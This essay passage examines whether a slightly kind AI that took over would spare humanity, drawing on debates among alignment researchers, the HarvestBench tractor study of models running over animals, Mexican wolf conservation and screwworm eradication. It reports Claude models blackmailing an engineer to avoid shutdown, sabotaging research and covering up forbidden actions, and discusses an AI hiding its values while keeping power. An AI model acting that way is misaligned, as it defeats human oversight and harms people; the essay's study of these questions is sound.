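Compassion helped our ancestors have more children, presumably by making them easier to trust and ally with. Soares replies that other traits could have served the same purpose. An agent can earn trust through a record of honesty, by having a mind that others can inspect, or by merging with its allies. Agents that do come to share one another's aims can still differ in how far they share them, how long their patience lasts and which kinds of cheating they notice. Soares also worries that, while we know to guard against the ways power corrupts people, a different sort of power might corrupt an AI in a way nobody was watching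 for.

Soares suspects that empathy depends on an accident of how brains work. Because humans are built alike, a person can predict others using the same parts of the brain that model himself, and imagining someone else's pain then easily causes real discomfort. An AI might have nothing that corresponds to human emotions, and might model people in a very different form from the one it uses to model itself, in which case the same training would produce no empathy. Soares compares people who know only human minds, and may not see how much about them could have been different, to someone who knows only horses and expects any good vehicle to be tasty when cooked.

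Soares's last argument is about an AI examining its own values. The AI might notice that it is kind to a smiling person in front of its camera but indifferent to people it cannot see. It could remove the inconsistency by becoming kind to everyone or by dropping the kindness. Soares admits that each of his examples is implausible on its own, but he argues that small differences in how a mind settles such conflicts can lead to large differences in what it ends up wanting.

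Reflection can strengthen kindness as well as weaken it, as Soares's own human example suggests: a man who enjoys sneering at his opponents has a slight doubt about it, and on reflection he stops. Much of the campaign for animal welfare has worked this way, by asking people who love dogs to think about pigs. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, nevertheless expects reflection to remove the kind of concern Christiano has in mind. He compares it to people's old regard for the spirits they believed made their crops grow. Their descendants lost that regard because they stopped thinking in terms of spirits, not because they became callous, and an AI might likewise stop thinking in terms of "existing weak agents" and their preferences. Christiano answered that this amounts to predicting that people, after enough thought, would give up nearly all their kindness to the creatures that happen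 to exist, and he doesn't believe it. Neither has much evidence, because nobody has reflected long enough to test the prediction.

### Optimization that does not stop

Christiano singled out one argument against his view as compelling. Evolution shaped human feelings while our ancestors were comparatively stupid, and humans then became clever so fast that evolution had little time to remove feelings that were no longer useful. If it had kept optimizing us as we got smarter, as developers do with an AI, we might eventually have stopped being so kind.

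Christiano adds that training would remove kindness only if kindness were a disadvantage, and that the size of the disadvantage matters a great deal. Suppose a kind version of an agent competes with an unkind one over many rounds. If kindness lowers its success by a millionth each round, then after a thousand rounds the ratio of kind to unkind agents is still 99.9% of what it was. If kindness lowers its success by a tenth, the ratio falls to half of one percent of its starting value after only fifty rounds. The slight kindness that might save us in Christiano's argument would seldom affect a score, so training would hardly reduce it. But he agrees that a long course of tasks in which kindness was a serious disadvantage would eventually remove it. This could happen to an agent that developers reward only for winning negotiations.

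Competition between finished AIs could have the same effect without any developer's involvement. A participant in the later debate expected slight concern for humans to wear away over many generations of AIs building other AIs. Another replied that a patient AI with such concern would see the danger, concentrate on keeping its power for as long as necessary, and act on its concern afterwards. Until then, it would behave just like its ruthless competitors, so competition could not eliminate it, and humans might not notice the difference.

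### Learning from the people who care

Alex Turner thinks such arguments dwell too much on evolution. In 2022, he and Quintin Pope argued that the useful evidence is how each person acquires values within a single lifetime. A genome sets up a brain with some fairly crude rewards and a way of learning. Most parents come to love their particular child through this process, even though the genome contains no description of that child. An AI also starts with crude rewards and a way of learning, so we should find out how the human process works before deciding that nothing like it could work in a machine. Turner says that calling humans kind "because they were selected to be" doesn't explain the mechanism. It also doesn't show that a machine would need to evolve to be kind, just as birds' evolution didn't show that aeroplanes would need to evolve to fly.

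On this view, variation between people is useful evidence rather than a weakness of the human example. Some people become vegans, and a few, like Edwin Pister, fight to save a pupfish, while most do neither. One of Turner's supporters noted that picking the kindest person in about a thousand takes only ten halvings of the group, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If so little selection yields someone who would go to such lengths for the weak, the process that made that person may be able to produce even greater concern, just as aircraft use the same aerodynamics as birds but can lift a ton, which no bird can.

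A critic replied that many people had thought about the mechanisms and concluded that they wouldn't carry over to AI. The critic argued that people behave decently partly because others are about as strong as they are, and that someone who had held absolute power since birth would probably not turn out well. Turner answered that this was an analogy, not an account of a mechanism. Another participant pointed out that parents have enormous power over small children and mostly love them. That is a fair reply to the claim about power in general, but parenthood is also the case in which natural selection most plainly favours concern for the weak.

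Turner conceded that he could fill in only parts of the mechanism. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now leads the company Safe Superintelligence, suggested a mechanism in a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He thinks it may be easier to build an AI that cares about all sentient life than one that cares only about humans, because the AI will be sentient too. He said that human empathy for animals exists, though it may not be big enough. He thinks this empathy emerges because "we model others with the same circuit that we use to model ourselves", which he considers the most efficient way to do it.

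Soares and Sutskever have nearly the same theory of empathy but draw opposite conclusions from it. Humans can model other people efficiently by reusing their self-model because other people are so similar to them. Whether this would be efficient for an AI depends on how much the AI has in common with the people it is modelling. Language models may have more in common with us than Soares allowed for in 2022, since the same network learns to continue the writing of all sorts of people and then to produce an AI assistant's replies. The two abilities probably share some machinery, but that doesn't guarantee sympathy, since a good con man can understand very well how his victim feels without caring about him.

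Patel, the podcast's host, raised a different problem. There may one day be trillions of AIs, so an AI that cared about sentient beings in general would mostly care about other AIs. The problem is worse if empathy goes first to those most like oneself, as the photographs of animals suggest. Sutskever accepted that care for sentient life might not be the best aim, but he still wanted it considered.

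He also called it a mystery how evolution gives people high-level desires, such as wanting to be well thought of. A gene can connect a reward to the smell of food, but no sense organ detects a good reputation. He gave up the idea that the genome might mark a place in the brain and make people care about whatever happens there, because children who have had half their brain removed still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half. Until someone has a better explanation, engineers who want to copy human concern for the weak will not know which mechanism to copy.

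### Pigs, boars and tractors

Christiano does not think anyone needs to copy concern for weaker beings into AIs deliberately. Developers train AIs to imitate people, who are somewhat kind, and reward them for seeming kind, in settings where AIs benefit from treating humans well. Yudkowsky expects such pressures to produce substitutes for kindness. He compares them to natural selection, which favoured people who sought out rich food and sex, but their descendants invented ice cream and contraception. Christiano answers that kindness to the weak survived the same change in circumstances, even though the pressures that produced it were weaker than those now acting on AIs.

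Language models learn from human writing, which gives mixed lessons about animals because it includes both sympathetic novels such as *Black Beauty* and many recipes for cooking meat. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) surveys several written tests of what models have learned from it. In one of them, SpeciesismBench, leading models recognized statements that rank beings by species but rarely condemned them. In another, MANTA, an everyday request contains an unstated animal welfare issue, and the model then faces three rounds of argument against any concern it has shown. These tests measure what models write, so they do not show what a model would do if it controlled machinery such as a tractor.

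Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026), in *HarvestBench*, gave nine models two simulated tractors each and a field of corn to harvest. When an animal is in the way, the autopilot stops and the model must choose what to do. It can drive over the animal without using extra fuel, swerve around it, which usually takes 2 units of fuel, or leave the pasture, which takes more. The tractors carry enough fuel to finish the harvest without hurting anything. In the terms of the sparing condition, the animal has no use (*u* is zero) and killing it saves 2 units of fuel, so a model that swerves is acting as if *w* were at least 2. Rocks, which damage the tractor, tested basic competence, and every model avoided at least 99% of them.

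Brazilek and colleagues told the models that their score depended on the harvest, teamwork and their morality, but did not define morality. Over 30 shifts each, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra ran over 3 of the 712 animals it met (0.4%), while the much older GPT-4o mini ran over 162 of 164. Terra still harvested the most corn. When the researchers removed the references to morality, Terra ran over every animal, and each of the six reasoning models with comparable results killed at least 84%.

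| Animals driven over | Morality in the instructions | No mention of morality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |

Claude Haiku 4.5's written reasoning about the same pig changed just as much. When the instructions mentioned morality, it noted that a pig is a living creature and that a moral agent would avoid harming it, but when they didn't, it called the pig "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free". The models evidently know that running over pigs is wrong by ordinary standards, and nobody had to tell them that morality covers animals. But most of them have no tendency to apply this knowledge unprompted, and even when prompted, they apply it unreliably. Adding four lines about how the tractor works, with no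 mention of animals, raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from about 4% to 39%.

Some models described the shift as a simulation, although the instructions told them to act as though it were real. They may therefore have killed animals they would have spared in reality, just as plenty of people who would brake for a hedgehog run over pedestrians in video games. But the models could have treated the shift as a game under both sets of instructions, and most still spent fuel to spare the animals when the instructions mentioned morality. Some models also killed more animals when swerving took more fuel. Claude Sonnet 5's kill rate rose from 17% to about 39% as the fuel needed rose from 1 unit to 8, which is how an agent with a modest *w* would behave.

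All nine models killed wild animals more often than farmed ones, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points, and all killed boars more often than pigs. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models were partly protecting the farmer's property. If so, some of what looks like *w* in these results is *u*, because a live pig is worth money to the farm. Protecting property can't have been a strong motive, since three of the models also killed every pig when morality wasn't mentioned. SpeciesismBench found the reverse order in models' writing, where they tended to justify harm to farmed animals and object to harm to other animals. Good behaviour in one setting also doesn't predict good behaviour in another. The travel agent test checks whether a model booking a trip will avoid animal cruelty that nobody has mentioned. Of the four models that took both this test and the tractor test, Gemini 2.5 Flash did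 best on the travel agent test and worst on the tractor test.

All these tests concern individual animals. An agent could swerve around every boar and still plough up the last meadow where a rare orchid grows. To test whether a model has the kind of value that leads people to protect the pupfish, someone would have to offer it a better harvest that would drive a species extinct.

### Training that carries over and training that does not

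A model that is kind only when its instructions mention morality has probably learned something narrow. Developers cannot test in advance how an AI would behave after a takeover, so any concern for humans would have to carry over from ordinary training to a situation unlike anything in it.

Some training does carry over. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on a known fault in Anthropic's older Claude models, which in fictional dilemmas would sometimes sabotage research, frame someone for a crime, or blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much of this material it fell to about 1%.

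They then got the same result with 3 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) instead of 85 million, using conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. The model trained on these conversations also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour, although none of them showed the AI resisting a temptation of its own. In another experiment, training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

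The stories worked partly because of what models had already been trained on. Kutasov and colleagues think that when Claude's safety training did not cover a situation, the model fell back on what it had learned from human writing, took the scenario for the opening of a dramatic story, and behaved as an AI in such a story would. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Models may pick up human kindness from human writing, as Christiano hopes, but they also pick up what humans have written about AIs, and much of that is about AIs turning on people.

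The experiments also bear on the argument that impressed Christiano. The improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, so further optimization does not necessarily remove them. Christiano would expect this result if good behaviour did not reduce the model's reward by much. A harder test would be to train a model for a long time on tasks where behaving decently lowers its reward.

Seven months later, Jack Lindsey gave a less optimistic account from inside the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Lindsey works on Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models. He writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions real incidents, including attacks on other people's computer systems and attempts to cover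 up forbidden actions. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues were describing the methods that had worked best, and they too found that training on cases close to the test did little to improve behaviour elsewhere. Given both accounts, it is plausible that developers can give an AI some concern for others that extends beyond its training, but it is unsafe to assume that they have done so.

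It may also be getting harder to check a model's motives. Lindsey reports that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers could at least read Haiku's remarks about the pig. If a model didn't write out its reasoning, they would need to look inside it to learn whether it had swerved for the pig's sake or for the score.

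## What the protected species gets

An AI that swerved for the pig's sake would have the kind of value that leads people to protect wildlife. If it valued humans in the same way, it would probably not wipe them out, but it might treat them as people treat protected animals. Conservation maintains a population, usually in a limited area. Conservationists set the terms, which often allow them to move animals, breed them in captivity and kill some of them.

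### Seven wolves and their descendants

By 1970, ranchers and government agents had wiped out the wild Mexican wolves of the southwestern United States, because wolves kill livestock. Breeders in the United States and Mexico then saved the subspecies with a captive population descended from seven animals. The first releases took place in Arizona in 1998. There were 4 wolves in the wild at the end of that year and at least 319 at the end of 2025, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Mexican Wolf Population Statistics* (2026).

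People manage these wolves closely. The agency's *Mexican Wolf Recovery Program Progress Report #27* (2025) counts another 347 in about 60 captive facilities. Managers there choose breeding pairs partly by their genes, and researchers work on contraception and on a lifetime reproductive plan for each wolf. Staff also place captive-born pups in wild dens. Of the 99 pups they placed between 2016 and 2023, 21 reached breeding age. In the United States, the wild wolves are allowed to live only between Interstate 40 and the Mexican border. At the end of 2025, 41% of them wore radio collars.

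The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service reports that managers removed wolves from the wild 283 times between 1998 and 2025: 110 times because of livestock, 79 because a wolf had crossed a boundary, 25 because it was a nuisance, and 69 for other reasons, such as medical care or a new mate. They released 154 of the wolves elsewhere in the United States, sent 19 to Mexico, kept 85 in captivity and killed 25. In 2007 they removed 23 wolves, and only 52 were left in the wild at the end of the year. When deciding where a captured wolf should go, managers consider what it can contribute to the population's recovery.

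The Mexican wolf programme is a success by the usual standards of conservation, and without it there would be no Mexican wolves. Even its critics mostly argue about the population as a whole. They object that removals strain a gene pool descended from seven founders, according to Western Livestock Journal's *Mexican wolf population climbs to 319 wolves*. The recovery plan aims for an average of at least 320 wild wolves in the United States over eight years. An AI with a similar plan for humans could keep a tiny fraction of the eight billion people now alive, choose their partners, sterilize or relocate them, and still meet its own standard for preserving humanity.

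### Pandas, earwigs and edited humans

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the comparison with conservation in *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another part of the online companion to their book. They mainly argue that an AI will probably end up with strange desires of its own and no humanlike wish to preserve the world it came into. They add that such a wish would not do us much good anyway, because people's wish to preserve nature is mixed with everything else they want. People rally to save pandas, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog went extinct with little notice, and people might prefer to eliminate malaria mosquitoes altogether. Conservation funding is similarly uneven, which supports their point.

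They then ask what people with unlimited technology would do about an animal like the screwworm fly, whose larvae eat living flesh. They doubt that most people would keep it exactly as it is. People might engineer it to numb its host, or to lay its eggs in plants. An AI with a similar mixture of values might find some human states of mind just as abhorrent, and create a new breed of humans with "music or loneliness edited out of them".

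This second reply rests on a guess about what people would do to a species they found horrible. The guess can be partly tested, because people are now deciding what to do about the screwworm.

### A fly that few people want

The New World screwworm lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals, including humans, and the larvae burrow into the flesh. From the 1950s, the United States and its neighbours drove it out of North and Central America by releasing vast numbers of flies sterilized with radiation. A female mates only once, so she leaves no young if her mate is sterile. Radiolab's *Return of the Flesh-Eaters* (2026) reports that a barrier of sterile flies at the border between Panama and Colombia cost about $15 million a year and saved more than $1 billion. In the sparing condition, *g* − *c* was therefore about $985 million a year. Nobody seems to have placed anywhere near that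 value on having screwworms in North America.

The barrier failed in about 2023, and the fly reached Texas in 2026. By 12 November there were 128 confirmed cases in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona (Kite 2026, *USDA reports sharp spike in New World screwworm infestations*). At the end of that month the fly was still spreading and sterile flies were in short supply (Davies 2026, *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest*). The government puts wolf pups into dens in two of these states, Arizona and New Mexico.

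Colossal Biosciences, a company better known for trying to bring back extinct animals, has proposed to end the problem with a *gene drive*. An ordinary gene passes to about half of a carrier's offspring, so a rare gene that gives no advantage usually stays rare. A gene drive passes to nearly all of them, so its share of the population can roughly double each generation at first. Colossal's version would make females infertile, so the population would collapse as the gene spread. If it spread through South America as well, the species could go extinct.

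In *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (2025), Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues considered whether that would be acceptable. The 19 authors include ethicists, ecologists and conservation biologists, and Gregory Kaebnick told Radiolab that he had looked for people who would be reluctant to eliminate a species. Most of them still found the case for eradicating the screwworm compelling, because it causes terrible suffering and its disappearance from North and Central America did no known ecological harm. They weighed this against the value the species may have simply as a species, but noted that claims about such value are highly contested.

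Kaebnick and colleagues were more cautious about the mosquitoes that spread malaria, even though the disease kills more than half a million people a year. People can end malaria by eliminating only the parasite, *Plasmodium*, with bed nets, vaccines and perhaps a gene drive that leaves the mosquitoes alive but unable to carry it. *Plasmodium* would still go extinct, but the group thinks that is easier to justify. They also rejected using gene drives against rats on islands if there was more than a negligible risk of wiping out rats everywhere. These conservation-minded scholars would protect rats as a species even though people poison them in huge numbers.

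Not everyone accepts even the screwworm's extinction. Greenpeace has lobbied against gene drives, according to *Policy advocacy for eradicating screwworm*, a forum post in favour of eradication. An essay from the Prindle Institute (2026) uses the philosopher Michael Sandel's phrase "drive to mastery" for the desire to remake the world to suit ourselves. The essay distinguishes controlling a species to prevent immense suffering from controlling it because it is inconvenient.

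The debate supports what Yudkowsky and Soares say about rewriting species more than what they say about exterminating them. Kaebnick and colleagues would allow deliberate extinction only in extremely rare cases, so even a species that conservationists dislike gets considerable protection. But Kaebnick and colleagues prefer to alter a species when that would solve the problem. A mosquito that cannot carry malaria is a small rewrite of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares describe. The screwworm is a candidate for extinction partly because nobody knows how to make it stop eating flesh. A more capable agent might know how to change almost anything it disliked about a species, so it would seldom need to choose between destroying the species and tolerating it.

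Humans might also look worse to such an agent than we expect. We kill tens of billions of land animals a year for food, many of them after miserable lives. An AI that had learned from people to care about suffering, and did so more consistently than they do, could see a strong case for altering us. Many vegetarians would welcome some of the results but would probably still want to be asked first.

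### Would a kind AI ask?

Humans can't ask a screwworm what it wants, but an AI could ask humans, and Christiano thinks this makes a great difference to how a slightly kind AI would treat them. Soares disagreed with him on this point too. He called the trait Christiano had in mind *pseudokindness* because he thought the word "kindness" carried too much baggage. He granted that if an AI devoted a trillionth of its resources to satisfying people's preferences in precisely the right way, there was a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he thought there were a great many ways to satisfy a weak agent's preferences, and that few of them would be good for the agent.

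An AI might simply grant people's wishes, for example, and only the most careful people would survive getting what they wished for. It might act on what people say they want, what their behaviour suggests they want, or what they would want after long reflection, and these can differ widely. Soares also asked what an AI would do with a baby. It might have to stop the baby from growing up to satisfy the baby's present preferences.

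He doubted that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to give all the fish in the world what they wanted, but he would rather spend it on a future in which the fish ended up "ascending and learning the meaning of friendship", since that fits better with his other values. A tiny budget for helping the weak is therefore less secure than it looks, because the helper may always prefer to spend the money on something slightly different.

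Christiano answered that ordinary people try a different plan if the creatures they are trying to help dislike the first one. He thought that some utilitarians might press on with help that the recipients considered as bad as murder, but that most people would consult the recipients first and respect their wish to run their own lives. He argued that a helper can avoid killing people by mistake without a complete theory of what those people would want on reflection.

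Soares replied that the creatures might never object, because they might agree to each step and still end up in a state they would have rejected at the outset. A teenager with unlimited power, for instance, could commit himself permanently to a foolish philosophy. By the end of the exchange, Soares nevertheless thought it somewhat more likely that an AI with alien values would keep people alive and warp them instead of killing them.

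The wolf programme cannot settle this dispute, because wolves can't discuss the plan with the people who run it. But we can look at how people have treated weaker people, who could object and did. For more than a century, Canada sent Indigenous children to residential schools that aimed to replace their languages and cultures, often against their parents' wishes. Many of the officials and teachers believed that they were helping. This is a serious counterexample to Christiano's view of ordinary helpers. He could fairly reply that Canada has since apologized, and that he was mainly arguing about whether a slightly kind AI would kill us or do something as bad.

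### Kindness to whom?

Habryka expects reflection to remove the concern for existing weak agents, in himself as well as in an AI. He suggested that an AI that cared about something humanlike might instead value an ideal that real humans resemble only slightly. For a language model, he speculated, that ideal might be a mind much better than ours at producing internet text.

Pug breeding is a mild example of what he fears. People who were fond of flat, babyish faces bred pugs to exaggerate them, and many pugs now struggle to breathe. The breeders' affection was real, but it was for certain features of dogs, and they changed the dogs to fit it.

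Christiano described Habryka's position as impartiality between creatures that exist and creatures that do not yet exist, which he thinks is very rare outside utilitarianism. Habryka answered that once he fully understood his own instinct to be kind, it might turn out not to be about existing creatures at all. He said he was not describing a trade of kindness for some other goal.

Conservation gives some support to each view. People spend money to preserve the Mexican wolf as it is, though a breeder could probably produce a prettier wolf that left cattle alone. This suggests that people are attached to what already exists, as Christiano would expect. But they are attached mostly to the subspecies. Managers treat individual wolves as carriers of its genes, whereas a person who wants to survive needs the AI to care about individuals.

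### Alive, well and without power

Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, thinks people might do very well under a superintelligence and still never regain any power. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he argues that an AI with even slight concern for humanity could give people a good life with very little of its resources. In the long run it would be short only of matter, not technology or skill, so it would have little reason to do a poor job with whatever matter it set aside for us.

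He estimates that about four billion galaxies are within reach. An AI that gave up a billionth of its resources, one of the levels of kindness Christiano discussed, would leave humans about four galaxies. Humans would be unimaginably rich but powerless, because the amount of matter a mind can use limits how much it can think, and no human could ever grow to match the AIs in charge.

In reply to the worry that an AI would treat us as we treat chickens, Nesov argues that farmed animals suffer as a side effect of how people extract value from them. Farmers crowd hens into cages because it makes eggs cheaper. A mature superintelligence would have no use for humans, so it would have no reason to keep them in similar conditions. In the sparing condition, hens number in the billions because their *u* is high, while pandas survive largely because of *w*. A species with a high *u* and a low *w* may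 therefore survive in enormous numbers but live very badly.

This is a good reason to expect that nobody would farm us if we are useless. But one of Nesov's readers suggested that AIs might keep us in order to trade with aliens, which Greenblatt also thinks is possible. In that case, our treatment would depend on what the aliens wanted to see. We may also be useful for some time before AIs can do everything without us.

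Nesov's forecast also requires AIs to care about humanity at least a little. Like Christiano, he thinks training on human writing might produce this concern, which he compares to how people would probably feel about a civilization of intelligent octopuses that they could save safely and with few resources. A commenter objected that humans have treated other species and Indigenous peoples badly, so an AI that learned from humans might be no better. Another called the outcome fragile, because slightly less concern would mean extinction and slightly more would mean a share of power. The second objection seems weak if sparing us takes as few resources as Nesov and Christiano believe. An AI could then give us anywhere from a billionth to a thousandth of its resources, a millionfold range, and we would still be alive and in charge of very little.

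Nesov concedes that a stingy AI might not keep anyone alive in the meantime. It could store genetic data and an archive of the internet, and rebuild humanity from them when convenient. He notes that this would kill everyone now living but preserve the future of humanity. Kaebnick similarly suggested that people could keep frozen screwworm eggs and bring the fly back if it turned out to matter.

### What could ants ask for?

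In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer doubts that humans could prevent all this by giving a much more powerful AI instructions on how to treat them. He imagines that ants have made humans serve them, and describes the results in seven short memoirs by the servants. He assumes that the humans do what the ants intended, and asks what ants could request using only the concepts ants have.

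Ants might ask for bridges and protection from anteaters. In the first memoir, the humans provide both and never study anything else, so they are helpless when a disease kills the colonies. In the second, the humans are free to act as they like and get deep satisfaction from spearing anteaters. They cover the land with anteater farms so they have anteaters to drop beside colonies and spear. The ants cannot complain about the farms because they don't know what a farm is.

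In the next three memoirs, the ants' rules are strict enough to prevent anteater farms, but they also prevent the humans from treating a fungal disease they understand, and the colonies collapse. One group may only carry on with the usual chores. Another may only give the ants information, and cannot explain infection to them. A third may only do things that an ant would recognize, such as steering a sick ant away from the nest, so it cannot use an antifungal.

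The sixth memoir comes closest to describing a nature reserve. The humans treat the Ant Hill as sacred and may not change it. They fill planet after planet with laboratories to protect it from disease and meteorites, but the ants can never leave Earth, because that would mean altering their hills. In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. The council decides to send some ants off at nearly the speed of light. Conitzer is not sure the council's question has an answer, since ants that could understand spaceships would no longer be much like ants.

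These stories show a limit to Christiano's remedy. A helper can consult us only about options we can understand. Patients agree to operations they don't understand, but they can get a second opinion. People under a single superintelligence would depend on it for both the plan and the explanation. Humans have one great advantage over ants because they can give general instructions, such as to change nothing about them without asking. Conitzer also allows that the gap between AI and humans may be smaller than the gap between humans and ants. With effort and help, people might then be able to follow the important decisions and take a useful part in them.

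### Having a say

The White Mountain Apache Tribe agreed in 2000 to let Mexican wolves live on its reservation in Arizona. It has signed the agreement that governs the wolf programme, alongside state and federal agencies. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service leaves details about the wolves on the tribe's land out of the published report, as its agreements with tribes require. The tribe can negotiate and could have refused to take part, but the wolves have no say in the programme's decisions about where they may live and which of them will breed.

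Conservation can secure a species' survival without giving it control over its own future. The wolf count has risen from 4 to 319 since 1998, but the wolves have no more control than they had then. Control doesn't guarantee survival either, since humanity could keep full control of its future and still destroy itself. The history of how people without a vote won one is better evidence about when the strong come to share power with the weak. They often won it by striking, rioting or refusing to fight, which works only against rulers who still need the people they rule.
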